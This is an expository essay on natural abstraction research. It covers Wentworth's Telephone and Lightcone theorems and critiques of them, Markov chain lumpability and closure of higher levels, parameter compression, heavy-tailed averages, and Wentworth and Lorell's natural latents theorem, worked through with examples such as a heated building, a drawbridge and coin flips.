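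The summary was small and much the same from different vantage points, and both results agree with the hypothesis. The evidence is limited because the figures come from one run on an artificial network, and the singular values do not directly measure information. A large singular value can reflect large fluctuations as well as a close relationship.

Wentworth hoped to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating small regions as approximately linear. This failed because chaos depends on how a system's path loops back towards its starting point, and a small region does not contain the whole loop. He and a colleague later tried to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, but that basically did not work either.

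### The Lightcone Theorem

The Telephone Theorem describes what happens as the number of layers goes to infinity, but any real calculation involves a finite system. Wentworth found that adding error terms to the argument gave weak results. *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), which he developed with contributions from David Lorell, instead obtains exact independence at a finite distance.

Suppose the houses on a long street are blue or white, and each tends to match its neighbours. In each round, the owners of either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered houses repaint. They choose colours at random, with probabilities that depend on their neighbours' current colours. If these probabilities match the street's original statistics, individual houses change colour, but each possible pattern for the whole street stays as likely as before. Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling.

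According to the theorem, after T rounds the colours of any groups of houses at least 2T apart are exactly independent, given the original colours of the whole street. After five rounds, this applies to groups ten or more houses apart. They are independent because no single owner's choice can have reached both groups. A choice can affect only the houses next door in the following round, so its influence spreads by at most one house per round. The theorem is named after the light cone in physics, the region that a signal from an event can reach without travelling faster than light.

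The original street is therefore a latent variable that makes distant parts of the final street independent, but it is as large as the final street. Wentworth next kept only the information about the original colours that helps to predict the final ones. Repainting gradually erases most of the other information. In the extreme case where owners always matched their neighbours exactly, all the houses would share one colour, which would never change.

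One reader objected that the theorem lets an observer ignore only information that could never have been relevant. Wentworth agreed that the result was fairly obvious in hindsight, but he wanted to build on it. His next step was to discard information about the original state that could have affected the outcome but almost always disappears in the noise.

This plan is difficult to apply because a few rounds leave much of the original detail in place, while many rounds require a long distance. On a street of 100 houses, the theorem gives no information about any pair of houses after 50 rounds. Wentworth left open how to find a good approximate summary and how to represent it compactly. The theorem also doesn't specify how to choose the regions, so it cannot identify the parts of a system. He expected different choices to lead to roughly the same overall summary, and a separate argument to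 divide that summary into individual concepts.

### Objections and replies

Chan, Lang and Jenner thought that writing the surviving quantity as fₙ made the Telephone Theorem sound more informative than it is. Since fₙ(Mₙ) is just the set of probabilities P(M₀|Mₙ), the first part of the theorem is close to a tautology, and the second means only that information cannot keep falling forever. The proof does not lead to energy, pressure or any other quantity with a recognisable meaning. Wentworth still saw a practical advantage, because looking for quantities that have the same value in neighbouring layers is much easier than calculating probabilities across a whole system.

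The theorem also doesn't limit the size of the surviving summary. If the clerks copied a whole encyclopedia without a mistake, the theorem would hold and the summary would be the whole encyclopedia. Wentworth had sometimes cited the theorem as showing that distant parts interact through a small summary, but when the reviewers objected, he agreed that he had claimed too much from intuitions about physics. He had acknowledged earlier that a summary is of little use if it leaves out only ten million variables from a mole of them, and that only observation could settle how small real summaries are.

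Another reader pointed out that the theorem describes how well ever more distant blankets reveal one fixed source, without varying what the observer wants to predict. The hypothesis also requires a single small summary of the source that works for predicting many different distant things. The theorem does not imply that such a summary exists, though the overlap between summaries in Wentworth's artificial network is some evidence for it.

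The most serious problem is that the Telephone Theorem describes the limit of infinite distance. The rotation of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise makes it irrelevant in another galaxy. The *Natural Abstractions* review therefore concluded that most interesting summaries exist only at finite distances. In Simon's example of a wandering cat, as time goes to infinity, an old sighting gives no information about where the cat is, so the theorem yields no useful summary. For many hours, though, the room where the cat was seen is an excellent summary, as the Simon-Ando theorem correctly implies. Chan, Lang and Jenner suggested looking for plateaus, which are stretches of distance over which the mutual information with the source hardly falls.

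Nate Soares had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he shared Wentworth's hope that concepts like "window" might resemble energy in a gas. In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023), however, he wrote that the mathematics disappointed him. He objected that the Telephone Theorem applies only to the infinite case and is not the limit of any sensible result about finite cases. He thought a theory with this limitation could not explain a world that contains finitely many windows.

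That is slightly too harsh, since the inequality behind the proof does limit losses in finite chains. If the source contains 10 bits, fewer than 100 layers can lose more than 0.1 bits each, however long the chain is. Nearly every layer in a chain of a million must therefore pass on almost all the information that reaches it. But very little may reach it, and the inequality does not identify which information survives, so Soares was right that the useful part is missing.

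Wentworth described a finite version to the reviewers that does not need a chain. Suppose 1,000 variables together carry at most 10 bits about some target, and we remove them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about the target. The total loss cannot exceed 10 bits, so at some stage removing any one of the remaining variables must lose no more than 0.01 bits, because the others can make up for it. Wentworth agreed that finite approximations were the right goal, and later admitted that reaching them was harder than he had expected.

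*Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* makes a more specific prediction for finite distances, based on Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents. As correlations between two observers weaken with distance, the best approximate summary they can share loses whole components one at a time, at distinct thresholds, rather than blurring gradually. The result applies to jointly Gaussian variables, and its author acknowledged that the real universe is not even approximately Gaussian.

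## Why changes inside a part often vanish at the level above

The Telephone Theorem describes how detail fades as an influence travels away from its source. Detail can also stop mattering without travelling. If two air molecules in a room trade places, the room's temperature stays the same. A change like this can vanish in the weak sense that it leaves a summary such as temperature unchanged now, even if it affects that summary later. It vanishes in a stronger sense if it also makes no difference to the summary's future.

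### Many detailed states with one summary

In Simon's heated building, room A's cubicles start at 24 and 16 degrees and room B's at 20 and 12. Swapping the temperatures of room A's two cubicles leaves its average at 20 degrees and doesn't affect any later average. The warm cubicle now faces the 12-degree one and loses heat faster, but the cool cubicle faces the 20-degree one and gains heat, so the total flow through the wall is the same.

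Suppose instead that the wall blocks all heat except at one doorway, which joins the first cubicle of each room at an exchange rate of 0.01 per hour. In general, when cells in a row exchange a conserved quantity, a group's average changes only through the flow at its boundary (*Initial-Trace Insufficiency and Entropy-Accounting Separation in Finite-Volume Coarse Graining*, 2026). The swap therefore affects the room's average only by making the cubicle beside the doorway 8 degrees cooler. That difference fades at 2 per hour, so it adds up to 4 degree-hours. At 0.01 per hour, the cubicle loses 0.04 degrees less through the doorway, which raises the room's average by about 0.02 degrees.

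The size of this effect depends on how quickly the temperature evens out across the room. If a thicker partition cut the exchange rate between the cubicles from 1 to 0.1 per hour, the same swap would shift the average by up to 0.16 degrees.

The mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the exact condition under which such details never matter in a Markov chain. Divide the chain's states into groups. As *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) explains, the chain is strongly lumpable if, for every pair of groups Aᵢ and Aⱼ, the total probability of moving into Aⱼ,

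Σ P(x,y), summed over all states y in Aⱼ,

is the same for every state x in Aᵢ. Kemeny and Snell's theorem is that the sequence of groups is itself a Markov chain, whatever the starting probabilities, if and only if this condition holds. Someone who knows the present group can then predict later groups as well as someone who knows the exact state.

The cat that wanders around the building meets this condition if every cubicle has a flap, because it leaves the room at 0.01 per hour from either one. If each room has only one flap, the rate is 0.01 from one cubicle and zero from the other, so the condition fails. The method in *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026) can still find the best approximation. It chooses the group rates q that minimise the mismatch QC − Cq, where Q contains the detailed rates and C records which state belongs to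 which group. For the single flap, the best leaving rate is 0.005 per hour, which is 0.005 too low for the cubicle with the flap and 0.005 too high for the other. These errors nearly cancel because the cat changes cubicles about once an hour and usually stays in the room for days.

Lumpability does not require weak links. If the original wall conducted heat as well as the partitions do, the current room averages would still be enough to predict future ones exactly. Weak links help when the lumpability condition fails, as it does with the doorway, because they limit how much the ignored detail can affect the summary.

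Another remedy is to add more quantities to the summary. Researchers call these closure variables, and *Learning Permutation-invariant Macroscopic Dynamics* (2026) describes a neural network that learns them from data. In the building with one doorway, the summary would need each room's average temperature and the temperature of the cubicle beside the door. With only two cubicles per room, these determine the other cubicle's temperature, so the summary is equivalent to the full description. In large systems, the summary can be much smaller than the full description. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (2026) describes a small network with 720 parameters whose training follows an equation for 15 summary quantities, almost to the limit of numerical precision.

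### Fluctuations that cancel

Most changes to a part alter the average across all the parts, but only slightly. If n parts vary independently and each has a standard deviation of σ, their mean has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The mean of a million parts therefore varies a thousandth as much as one part.

The Ehrenfest model, a standard example from statistical physics, describes gas molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule chosen at random may move to the other chamber. The share of molecules in the left chamber typically differs from one half by about 8 percentage points when there are 40 molecules, and by 0.05 points when there are a million.

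This cancellation depends on independence. If every pair among a million parts has a correlation of just 1%, the mean varies a tenth as much as one part, and adding more parts barely reduces that variation. For example, a power company can ignore when each household boils a kettle, but not a cold evening when they all turn up the heating.

### Parameters that barely matter

Changes to the rules that parts follow can also vanish at the level above. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes the compression of states, where a few summaries are enough to predict a system's future, from the compression of parameters, where large-scale behaviour depends on only a few combinations of the numbers in the detailed rules.

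Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, measured the second kind in two simulated systems. They used the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the probabilities of the observations change when the parameters change slightly. Each eigenvalue belongs to one combination of parameters, and a large eigenvalue means the observations are sensitive to that combination.

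Their first system was a row of sites along which particles hop. Seven parameters gave the chances of staying put or moving one, two or three sites in either direction, and each started at 1/7. After one step, all seven parameters were equally easy to measure from the particles' positions. After several steps, the eigenvalues covered many orders of magnitude. The largest corresponded to the rate at which particles appear or disappear, followed by the average drift and then the rate of spreading. The remaining combinations of parameters affected only finer features of the distribution's shape.

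These features fade because the total of many small hops approximately follows a bell curve. Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 1.75 for a single hop and 2.99 after a hundred hops, compared with 3 for a bell curve. As a result, nobody can work out the bond angle of a water molecule by watching a drop of ink spread, or needs the angle to predict the spreading.

The second system was the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Machta and colleagues used a 64 × 64 grid with 13 parameters, one for an external magnetic field and the others for the links between nearby magnets. They set it at its critical point, the temperature at which aligned regions of every size appear. They then repeatedly discarded half of the observed magnets in a checkerboard pattern. The two largest eigenvalues, which correspond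 to temperature and the external field, hardly shrank, while the others shrank by a roughly constant factor at each step.

Physicists call this kind of repeated coarsening renormalization. They call a combination of parameters "irrelevant" if its effects fade as the coarsening is repeated, and "relevant" if it continues to control large-scale behaviour. Different materials can therefore behave alike on a large scale if they differ only in irrelevant combinations.

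Machta and colleagues found similar hierarchies in models of radioactive decay, cell signalling and a neural network. Measuring the least important parameter combination they plotted would take about 10¹⁰ times as much data as measuring the most important one. They also pointed out that the hierarchy depends on observing collective behaviour, so an experiment designed to isolate one parameter at a time may not find it. Many sciences have no clear gap between small and large scales, so researchers cannot simplify their models as systematically as physicists can.

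### Regulation and error correction

A thermostat reduces temperature changes by opposing them. Its gain, G, is the size of its correction per unit of remaining error. If a disturbance would have shifted the temperature by d without the thermostat, the remaining error e satisfies e = d − Ge, so e = d/(1 + G). A gain of 19 reduces any disturbance to a twentieth of its size, so an open window that would have cooled a room by 10 degrees cools it by half a degree.

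The disturbance still makes the heater burn more fuel, so someone could tell from the gas meter that the window was open, even if they couldn't tell from the thermometer. Regulators also have limits. If the open window would cool the room by 10 degrees and the heater can make up for only 8, the room cools by 2 degrees, and any further cooling lowers its temperature by the full amount.

Error correction protects information in a similar way. Suppose a device stores each bit in three places and takes a majority vote. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the vote is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. This protection fails if one power surge damages all three copies, for the same reason that averaging fails when parts vary together.

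### Levels that predict themselves

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives a general account of when a higher level is self-contained, using computer software as its model. When a program calculates c = a + b, the result depends on the values of a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors.

They defined three kinds of closure. A summary process Z is informationally closed if the full history of the detailed system X predicts Z's future no better than Z's own history does:

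I(past of X; future of Z) = I(past of Z; future of Z)

Suppose we group detailed histories that lead to the same predictions about Z, and then group histories of Z alone by the same rule. Z is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one, so that every distinction that matters for predicting Z's future appears in Z's own history. Rosas and colleagues proved that causal closure is equivalent to informational closure.

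Computational closure is defined by comparing the simplest machines that can predict each level. Each state of a machine groups the histories that lead to the same prediction of the future. Z, a summary of the detailed system X, is computationally closed if merging states of X's machine gives Z's machine. If Z summarises only the present state of X, informational closure implies computational closure, but the reverse does not hold.

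The counterexample is a chain with four states. States 1 and 2 form group A, and states 3 and 4 form group B. The chain moves from states 1 and 3 to either member of A with equal probability, and from states 2 and 4 to either member of B with equal probability. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of groups looks like a series of fair coin flips. An observer who sees only the groups would conclude that nothing more can be predicted. But anyone who knows the exact state can predict the next group with certainty, so the groups leave out a full bit of relevant information at every step. A level can therefore seem self-contained when observed alone, even if what happens next at that level depends entirely on the detail below.

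Rosas and colleagues also connected their theory to Kemeny and Snell's condition. Under mild assumptions, a summary of the present state is informationally closed only if the states of the detailed system's predictive machine are strongly lumpable, and any strongly lumpable grouping of those states gives a closed level. They called lumpability "the exception and not the rule", so closed levels need an explanation.

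One explanation is symmetry. In *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, Rosas (2025) considered changes to a system's state that leave its rules the same, so that p(gx′|gx) = p(x′|x) for every change g. He proved that grouping the states that these changes turn into one another gives a closed level. Each smaller set of symmetries gives a finer closed level nested inside that one. For the cat with a flap in every cubicle, swapping the labels of the first and second cubicles in both rooms leaves all the rates unchanged, and the resulting groups are the two rooms. Removing one pair of flaps breaks this symmetry.

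Closure does not guarantee that a summary stays informative. Relabelling the rooms also leaves the rates unchanged, which gives a summary of only whether the cat is in a first or second cubicle. This summary is as closed as "which room", but after three hours its value gives almost no information about its starting value. Rosas and colleagues acknowledged that even pure noise is informationally closed. They excluded it because its predictive machine has only one state and so does no computation. A useful summary has to be closed and also slow to change, or at least predictable over the period that matters.

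When both conditions hold, tracking only the higher level can take far less computation. Suppose an observer of the Ehrenfest model has a noisy reading of every molecule's position. Rosas calculated that a supercomputer would need about fourteen days to update the probabilities of all possible arrangements of 40 molecules once, and forty thousand years for 50 molecules. Updating only the probabilities for the number of molecules in one chamber would take a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). The quick method loses a little information about the count because it uses only the total of the sensor readings, not the individual readings.

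Error correction can also produce a closed level. A Hopfield network is a simple model of memory in which neurons are either on or off and their connections pull the network towards stored patterns. If a few neurons are in the wrong state, input from the others tends to correct them. Rosas and colleagues showed that the network's next state depends only on how closely its current state matches each stored pattern.

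In the 2025 paper, Rosas trained networks of 20 × 20 neurons on the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. He then tested how well each summary's current value predicted its value 250 steps later. Summaries based on symmetry, such as which letter the network resembled regardless of its orientation, did substantially better than random groupings of the same size.

These examples are more regular than most real systems. To prove that an Ising model's energy is closed, Rosas and colleagues assumed that swapping any two magnets would leave it unchanged. That is not true on an ordinary grid, where only nearby magnets interact. Rosas noted that symmetry is sufficient but not necessary for closure, so less regular systems may also have closed levels. Finding these levels in real data is still difficult because the predictive machines of large systems are hard to estimate.

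A closed level can also stop being closed when someone intervenes. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) points out that an intervention may change the rates differently for states within the same group. If a visitor blocks one of the cat's flaps, knowing which room the cat is in is no longer enough to predict where it will go. Even years of observations from before the visit would not reveal this.

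### When small changes grow

Changing a single letter of DNA can leave a protein unchanged or cause disease. The letters GAG code for the amino acid glutamic acid. If the last letter changes to A, they still code for glutamic acid and the protein stays the same. If the middle letter changes to T, they code for valine instead, and at one position in a haemoglobin gene this change causes sickle cell disease in people who inherit it from both parents. The error does not average out across the body's cells because every cell has copies of the same gene.

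A spark can grow in a similar way, since each burning tree may set light to others. If each tree ignites 0.9 others on average, one spark burns about ten trees before the fire dies out. If each ignites 1.1 others, the hundredth round of ignitions involves nearly 14,000 trees on average, if there are enough trees left to burn. The outcome depends mainly on whether the average number of trees each one ignites is above or below 1, and little on the details of the spark. That average often depends on large-scale conditions such as dryness and wind, so a forest manager can predict the danger of a large fire without knowing which spark will start it.

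A threshold hides a small change unless the change crosses it. If a circuit breaker trips at 16 amps, an extra 0.02 amps trips it only when the current is already within 0.02 amps of the limit. If the current is equally likely to be anywhere in a 10-amp range that includes the limit, the chance of this is 0.2%. But some systems spend most of their time near a threshold. A mousetrap, for example, is set so that a tiny push will release it.

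With enough opportunities, even very unlikely triggers occur. For example, Gwern notes in *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* that a one-in-a-billion event happens about eight times a month in a world of 8 billion people.

Averages are also unreliable when a few parts are far larger than the rest. Many quantities that are products of several factors are lognormal, which means their logarithms follow a bell curve. The table shows how much the average of a million independent lognormal quantities varies. Its first column is the factor by which a quantity grows when its logarithm rises by one standard deviation.

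| Factor per standard deviation | Standard deviation of the average, relative to its expected value |
|---|---|
| 2.7 | 0.13% |
| 7.4 | 0.7% |
| 20 | 9% |
| 55 | 300% |

In the last case, a million parts are far too few for a stable average, because most of the expected total comes from rare, extremely large values. The Cauchy distribution has even heavier tails, and the average of a million independent values from it varies exactly as much as a single value.

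Heavy tails also affect how people should explain extreme events. The economist Scott Sumner has argued that such events generally have several causes, but *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) argues that outliers usually have one. Which view is right depends on the distribution. A very large sum usually comes from many somewhat high variables if they follow a bell curve, but from one enormous variable if they are heavy-tailed.

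### The causal backbone objection

*The causal backbone conjecture*, by the LessWrong author tailcalled, uses these exceptions to argue against theories based on information. It starts from the fact that everything that happens uses limited resources, such as energy, space and time. When causes conflict, the one with more resources tends to win. Most of the world's complexity has almost no influence on where these resources go, but a few things, such as the sun, large companies and certain individuals, have a great deal. Sudden shifts in resources can ruin anyone who isn't prepared for them. On this view, any successful agent must model the "universal backbone" of large causes, and details elsewhere matter only if they affect the agent directly.

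The objection was a response to Wentworth's Gooder Regulator Theorem, according to which a regulator that can solve a rich enough set of tasks involving a system must model the system. Tailcalled thinks that no agent faces such a rich set of tasks, and that trying to prepare for one would lead to information overload.

This rests on a model of how influence spreads, which tailcalled proposed in *Latent variable models, network models, and linear diffusion of sparse lognormals*. In the model, effects mostly add together and spread out, as when a fireplace and a cup of tea both warm a cold person. Occasionally they multiply instead, as when a skilled entrepreneur and a market opportunity together make a business. Most germs, for example, make little difference to anyone, but one that spreads easily enough between people can start an epidemic.

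The objection is right that measuring relevance in bits has a weakness: mutual information does not measure what is at stake. An event with a one-in-a-million chance of happening each day has an entropy of about 0.00002 bits per day, so a summary that omits it loses at most that much information about it. But if the event would cost a trillion dollars, the expected loss is a million dollars a day. A summary can therefore preserve nearly all the mutual information and still leave out what a decision-maker most needs to know.

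The positive part of the conjecture is weaker. Tailcalled says it is true "almost by definition" that causes with more resources usually win, so the claim gives little help in finding those causes. A virus has almost no resources when it first infects someone. By tailcalled's account, it becomes important by drawing on existing resources, such as a large population without immunity. The same is true of a spark in a dry forest. Someone who wants warning of large changes should therefore watch for such resources and how close they are to a threshold, as well as for whatever is already powerful. Not every agent needs to model the top of the backbone. A mouse depends completely on the sun, but it can escape a cat without knowing anything about the sun except whether it is light out.

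The objection is also partly compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis. Once an epidemic has started, tailcalled expects its other effects, such as missed work, to depend directly on how many people are infected. That number is the kind of summary the hypothesis predicts. Large causes are also easy for many different observers to notice. But the objection does rule out choosing summaries only by how well they predict on an average day.

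### Testing whether a change will vanish

Whether a change vanishes depends on what someone wants to predict. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) measures this with the closure defect, which compares two ways of getting a summary of the system's later state. The first is to run the system from a detailed starting state and summarise the result. The second is to summarise the starting state and predict the later summary from that alone. The closure defect is the largest difference between the two answers over all the starting states under consideration. If it is no more than a chosen tolerance, the details left out of the summary can be ignored.

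In practice, a test could go as follows:

1. Choose a quantity to predict, a period of time and an acceptable error.
2. Set up two copies of the system, in an experiment or a simulation, with the same summary but details that differ as much as they realistically could. Changing the details directly is safer than relying on past records of the summary, which can look like coin flips even when the detail determines everything.
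3. Run both copies and compare the chosen quantity throughout the period. If the difference grows at each step, find out what would stop it, and when.
4. Repeat the comparison with the same change in many parts at once, near any known threshold, and after any intervention that someone is planning.
5. For events too rare to show up in the trials, estimate their probability and multiply it by their cost.

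In the building with one doorway, swapping room A's cubicles passes this test if the goal is to predict the room's average temperature to within 0.1 degrees. If an alarm sounds when the average falls to 19 degrees, which takes about 70 hours, the swap delays the alarm by about an hour. The swap therefore fails the test if the goal is to predict when the alarm will sound to within a few minutes.

The choice of period matters because there may be no way to find out whether a detail will ever become important. Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, noted that a finite deterministic system must eventually repeat itself, so a long enough search would answer the question. For infinite systems, he constructed an example in which answering it is equivalent to deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do in general.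 Even in that example, an algorithm can compute which details are needed at any specified time.

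## Which summaries different observers must share

Two observers could ignore all the same details and still describe what remains in different terms. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two models can make exactly the same predictions but have completely different internal structures. Chan, Lang and Jenner looked for a theorem implying convergence in 2023 and found none. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves one for a limited set of cases. The theorem gives the exact condition under which one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's, without knowing which one the other agent uses.

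Suppose that every morning five school employees and five bakery employees cross the drawbridge from the earlier example. The bridge is up as often as before, and each person has the same chance of being late as Ann or Bo did. Two analysts, Alice and Bob, see only the attendance records, X₁ for the school and X₂ for the bakery, and they agree on the probability of every combination. Alice explains the connection between the records with a variable for whether the bridge is up. Bob uses a variable for which ship is passing, with "none" as one of its values. Anyone who knows Bob's variable can work out Alice's, because the bridge goes up only for ships. Wentworth and Lorell asked when Alice could be sure that her variable can be worked out from Bob's, whichever variable he chose.

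### Mediators and redunds

A latent variable Λ is a **mediator** between two parts if they are independent given Λ:

P(X₁,X₂|Λ) = P(X₁|Λ) P(X₂|Λ)

It is a mediator to within ε bits if a model with this structure has a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most ε from the true probabilities:

D(P(X₁,X₂,Λ) ‖ P(Λ)P(X₁|Λ)P(X₂|Λ)) ≤ ε

For two parts, this divergence equals I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information one part still gives about the other once Λ is known. The bridge's position is an exact mediator because nothing else connects the ten journeys.

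A latent variable Λ′ is a **redund** if each part alone determines it, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. It is a redund to within ε bits if H(Λ′|X₁) and H(Λ′|X₂) are both at most ε. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bike in a photograph, which is visible in any small patch of the bike's frame.

One person's arrival time leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the bridge's position, five people's arrival times leave about 0.04 bits, and twenty people's leave about 0.00001. A natural latent must be both a mediator and a redund, so the bridge's position is a good approximate natural latent for the school and the bakery but a poor one for two individual commuters.

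### Why a mediator determines every redund

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if Λ is a mediator between some parts and Λ′ is a redund over the same parts, then Λ determines Λ′. The exact version for two parts has a short proof.

1. Because Λ′ is a redund, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal.
2. Fix Λ at any one value. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
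3. Two independent quantities can be equal every time only if neither of them varies. If each could take two values, they would sometimes differ.
4. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell proved the approximate version with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives an alternative proof using entropy. An argument of the second kind needs two facts:

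H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁,Λ)

I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₂,Λ)

The first equation divides the uncertainty about Λ′ into the amount that learning X₁ would remove and the amount that would remain. The second limits what X₁ can reveal about Λ′. If X₂ nearly determines Λ′, then X₁ can reveal much about Λ′ only by revealing something about X₂, and a good mediator leaves little of that to reveal. Extra knowledge never increases entropy on average, so combining the two gives

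H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂)

If the mediation error is at most ε and each redundancy error is at most δ, Λ determines Λ′ to within ε + 2δ bits.

### From the theorem to translation

A natural latent is a redund, so every other mediator determines it. It is therefore the smallest mediator, because any other contains at least the same information. Bob's ship variable, for example, contains the bridge's position and also the ship's identity. A natural latent is also a mediator, so it determines every other redund and is the largest one. Anything you could learn from the school's record alone and also from the bakery's record alone must be a function of the bridge's position. Any two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other and contain the same information, possibly under different labels.

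This guarantees Alice that if her latent is natural and Bob's is a mediator, his determines hers. Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that a mediator must be natural for Alice to have this guarantee. Bob could use the school's attendance record, X₁, as his latent. It is a mediator because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. Under the guarantee, X₁ must then determine Alice's latent. Bob could also choose X₂, so X₂ must determine it too. Her latent is therefore a redund as well as a mediator. The converse requires Alice's latent to be a mediator, because a constant is a function of anything Bob might choose but gives her no information.

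The proof of the converse relies on Bob using one of the two attendance records to explain both, which few people would do. Alice and a more typical Bob might share many variables that are not natural latents, but Alice couldn't be certain of this in advance.

The guarantee also does not imply that Bob has the same concept, because his latent must contain the bridge's position but might mix it with much other information. Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect a closer match. A system has an incentive to keep only the smallest mediator if it predicts one part from another through a narrow channel, and to track the largest redund if it must work when some of its inputs are missing. Where a natural latent exists, both incentives favour it.

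### Two thousand flips of a coin

Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example has separate variables for the mediator and the redund. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which amounts to recording whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The first median is an approximate redund, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second batch usually allows a confident guess. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A batch gives the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is substantially uncertain only for the roughly 6% of biases that are this close to one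 half.

According to the theorem, the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058 bits, or about 0.12. Only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero here, so counting them separately reduces the bound to 0.058. The actual uncertainty about the median given the bias is about 0.041 bits.

The median is not a natural latent, because it is a poor mediator. Even if we know that both batches have more heads than tails, the first batch still helps to predict whether the second has 510 heads or 990. The bias is a good mediator, but no batch can reveal it exactly. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth is a compromise. Either batch leaves about 0.33 bits of uncertainty about the rounded value, and the rounded value only partly explains the connection between the batches.

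### When natural latents exist

For two parts, an exact natural latent exists if and only if the parts are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. A redund supplies the constraint, because f₁(X₁) must always equal f₂(X₂), and a mediator makes the parts independent once its value is fixed. The clerks' coloured cards nearly meet this condition, since the original card and the twentieth copy always have the same colour and their digits share only 0.0001 bits of information. Timescale separation produces natural latents in the same way, with the slow variable as the constraint between earlier and later states.

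Temperature is the standard physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, any chunk with enough molecules gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so estimates from different chunks almost always agree closely. Chaos makes the detailed states of well-separated chunks nearly independent once the temperature is known. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* extends the example to a gas in a piston that can exchange heat and molecules with its surroundings. The chunks then share temperature, pressure and density. Any two of these determine the third by the ideal gas law, so different pairs are equivalent natural latents.

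Some systems have no natural latent beyond a rough approximation. Three flips of a biased coin are independent given the bias, but one flip reveals very little about it. A redund would have to be a function of a single flip, which the other flips do not determine, so the only exact redund is a constant, and a constant leaves the flips dependent on each other. If 1,000 flips are split into two groups of 500, each group gives a good estimate of the bias. For the same reason, a natural latent for dogs needs large random groups of dogs as its parts, because a single dog may have three legs, while a sample of a thousand shows that dogs usually have four.

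Grouping parts helps because errors add up over parts. The mediation error for n parts is the sum of n − 1 terms, each measuring how much one more part depends on the earlier ones given Λ. If each term is 0.001 bits, a thousand parts have an error of about 1 bit. The older version of the theorem, for a weaker kind of redundancy, also adds up the redundancy errors over all the parts. Merging parts can only reduce both kinds of error. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* notes that two or three parts are enough to establish that two agents' latents match. But a latent for two large groups need not explain how the members of one group are related.

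### Testing the three assumptions

Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions, divide the observations the same way, and use latents that explain all the dependence between the parts.

Observers whose predictions differ only slightly can have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that is supposed to carry a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, so the divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. But Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is a constant, and each latent is natural to within about a billionth of a bit under that observer's own predictions.

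One reader replied that concepts ought to behave this way, since a short but decisive paper can change how a researcher divides up a whole subject. The disagreement would also end if Alice and Bob saw both ends of a single transmission, because that evidence would overwhelm odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1. The counterexample is therefore most damaging for parts of the world that the agents have not yet observed, including new situations where people might most want to know what an AI system's concepts refer to.

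One partial remedy is to construct the latents by redrawing each variable at random given the others. This limits how much the latents' implications can differ, although the limit gets looser as the number of variables grows. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* provides another partial remedy by proving that if a latent stays natural however the mixture is weighted, it is natural for each distribution in the mixture.

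Wentworth and Lorell assumed that the agents can agree on how to divide up the observations. For a gas this assumption is fairly safe, since many choices of well-separated chunks give the same latent. It is less safe when two pistons containing different gases push against each other. The pistons settle at equal pressure but may have different temperatures and densities. An agent who compares one piston with the other finds only the pressure, while an agent who compares chunks within one piston finds the temperature and density as well. Both are right about the parts they chose, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either choice.

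The most demanding requirement is that Bob have a mediator. He could predict as well as Alice by memorising how often each combination of attendance records occurs, with no variable for what connects them. Treating this as a constant latent gives a mediation error of about 0.9 bits, and the bound on Alice's one-bit variable rises to about 1 bit, so it guarantees nothing. Agreement on predictions is therefore not enough for convergence. Something else, such as limited memory, has to lead both agents to explain the connection with a latent variable.

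### The cost of sharing a concept

A little noise can destroy an exact natural latent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* considers two copies of a fair bit, one of which has a 1% chance of being replaced by a fresh random bit. The copies share 0.955 bits of information, but their only exact redund (a variable that can be computed from either copy alone) is a constant. If f₁ computes the redund from the first copy and f₂ from the second, they must agree on every pair of values that can occur. The noise makes all four pairs possible, so f₁(0) = f₂(1) = f₁(1).

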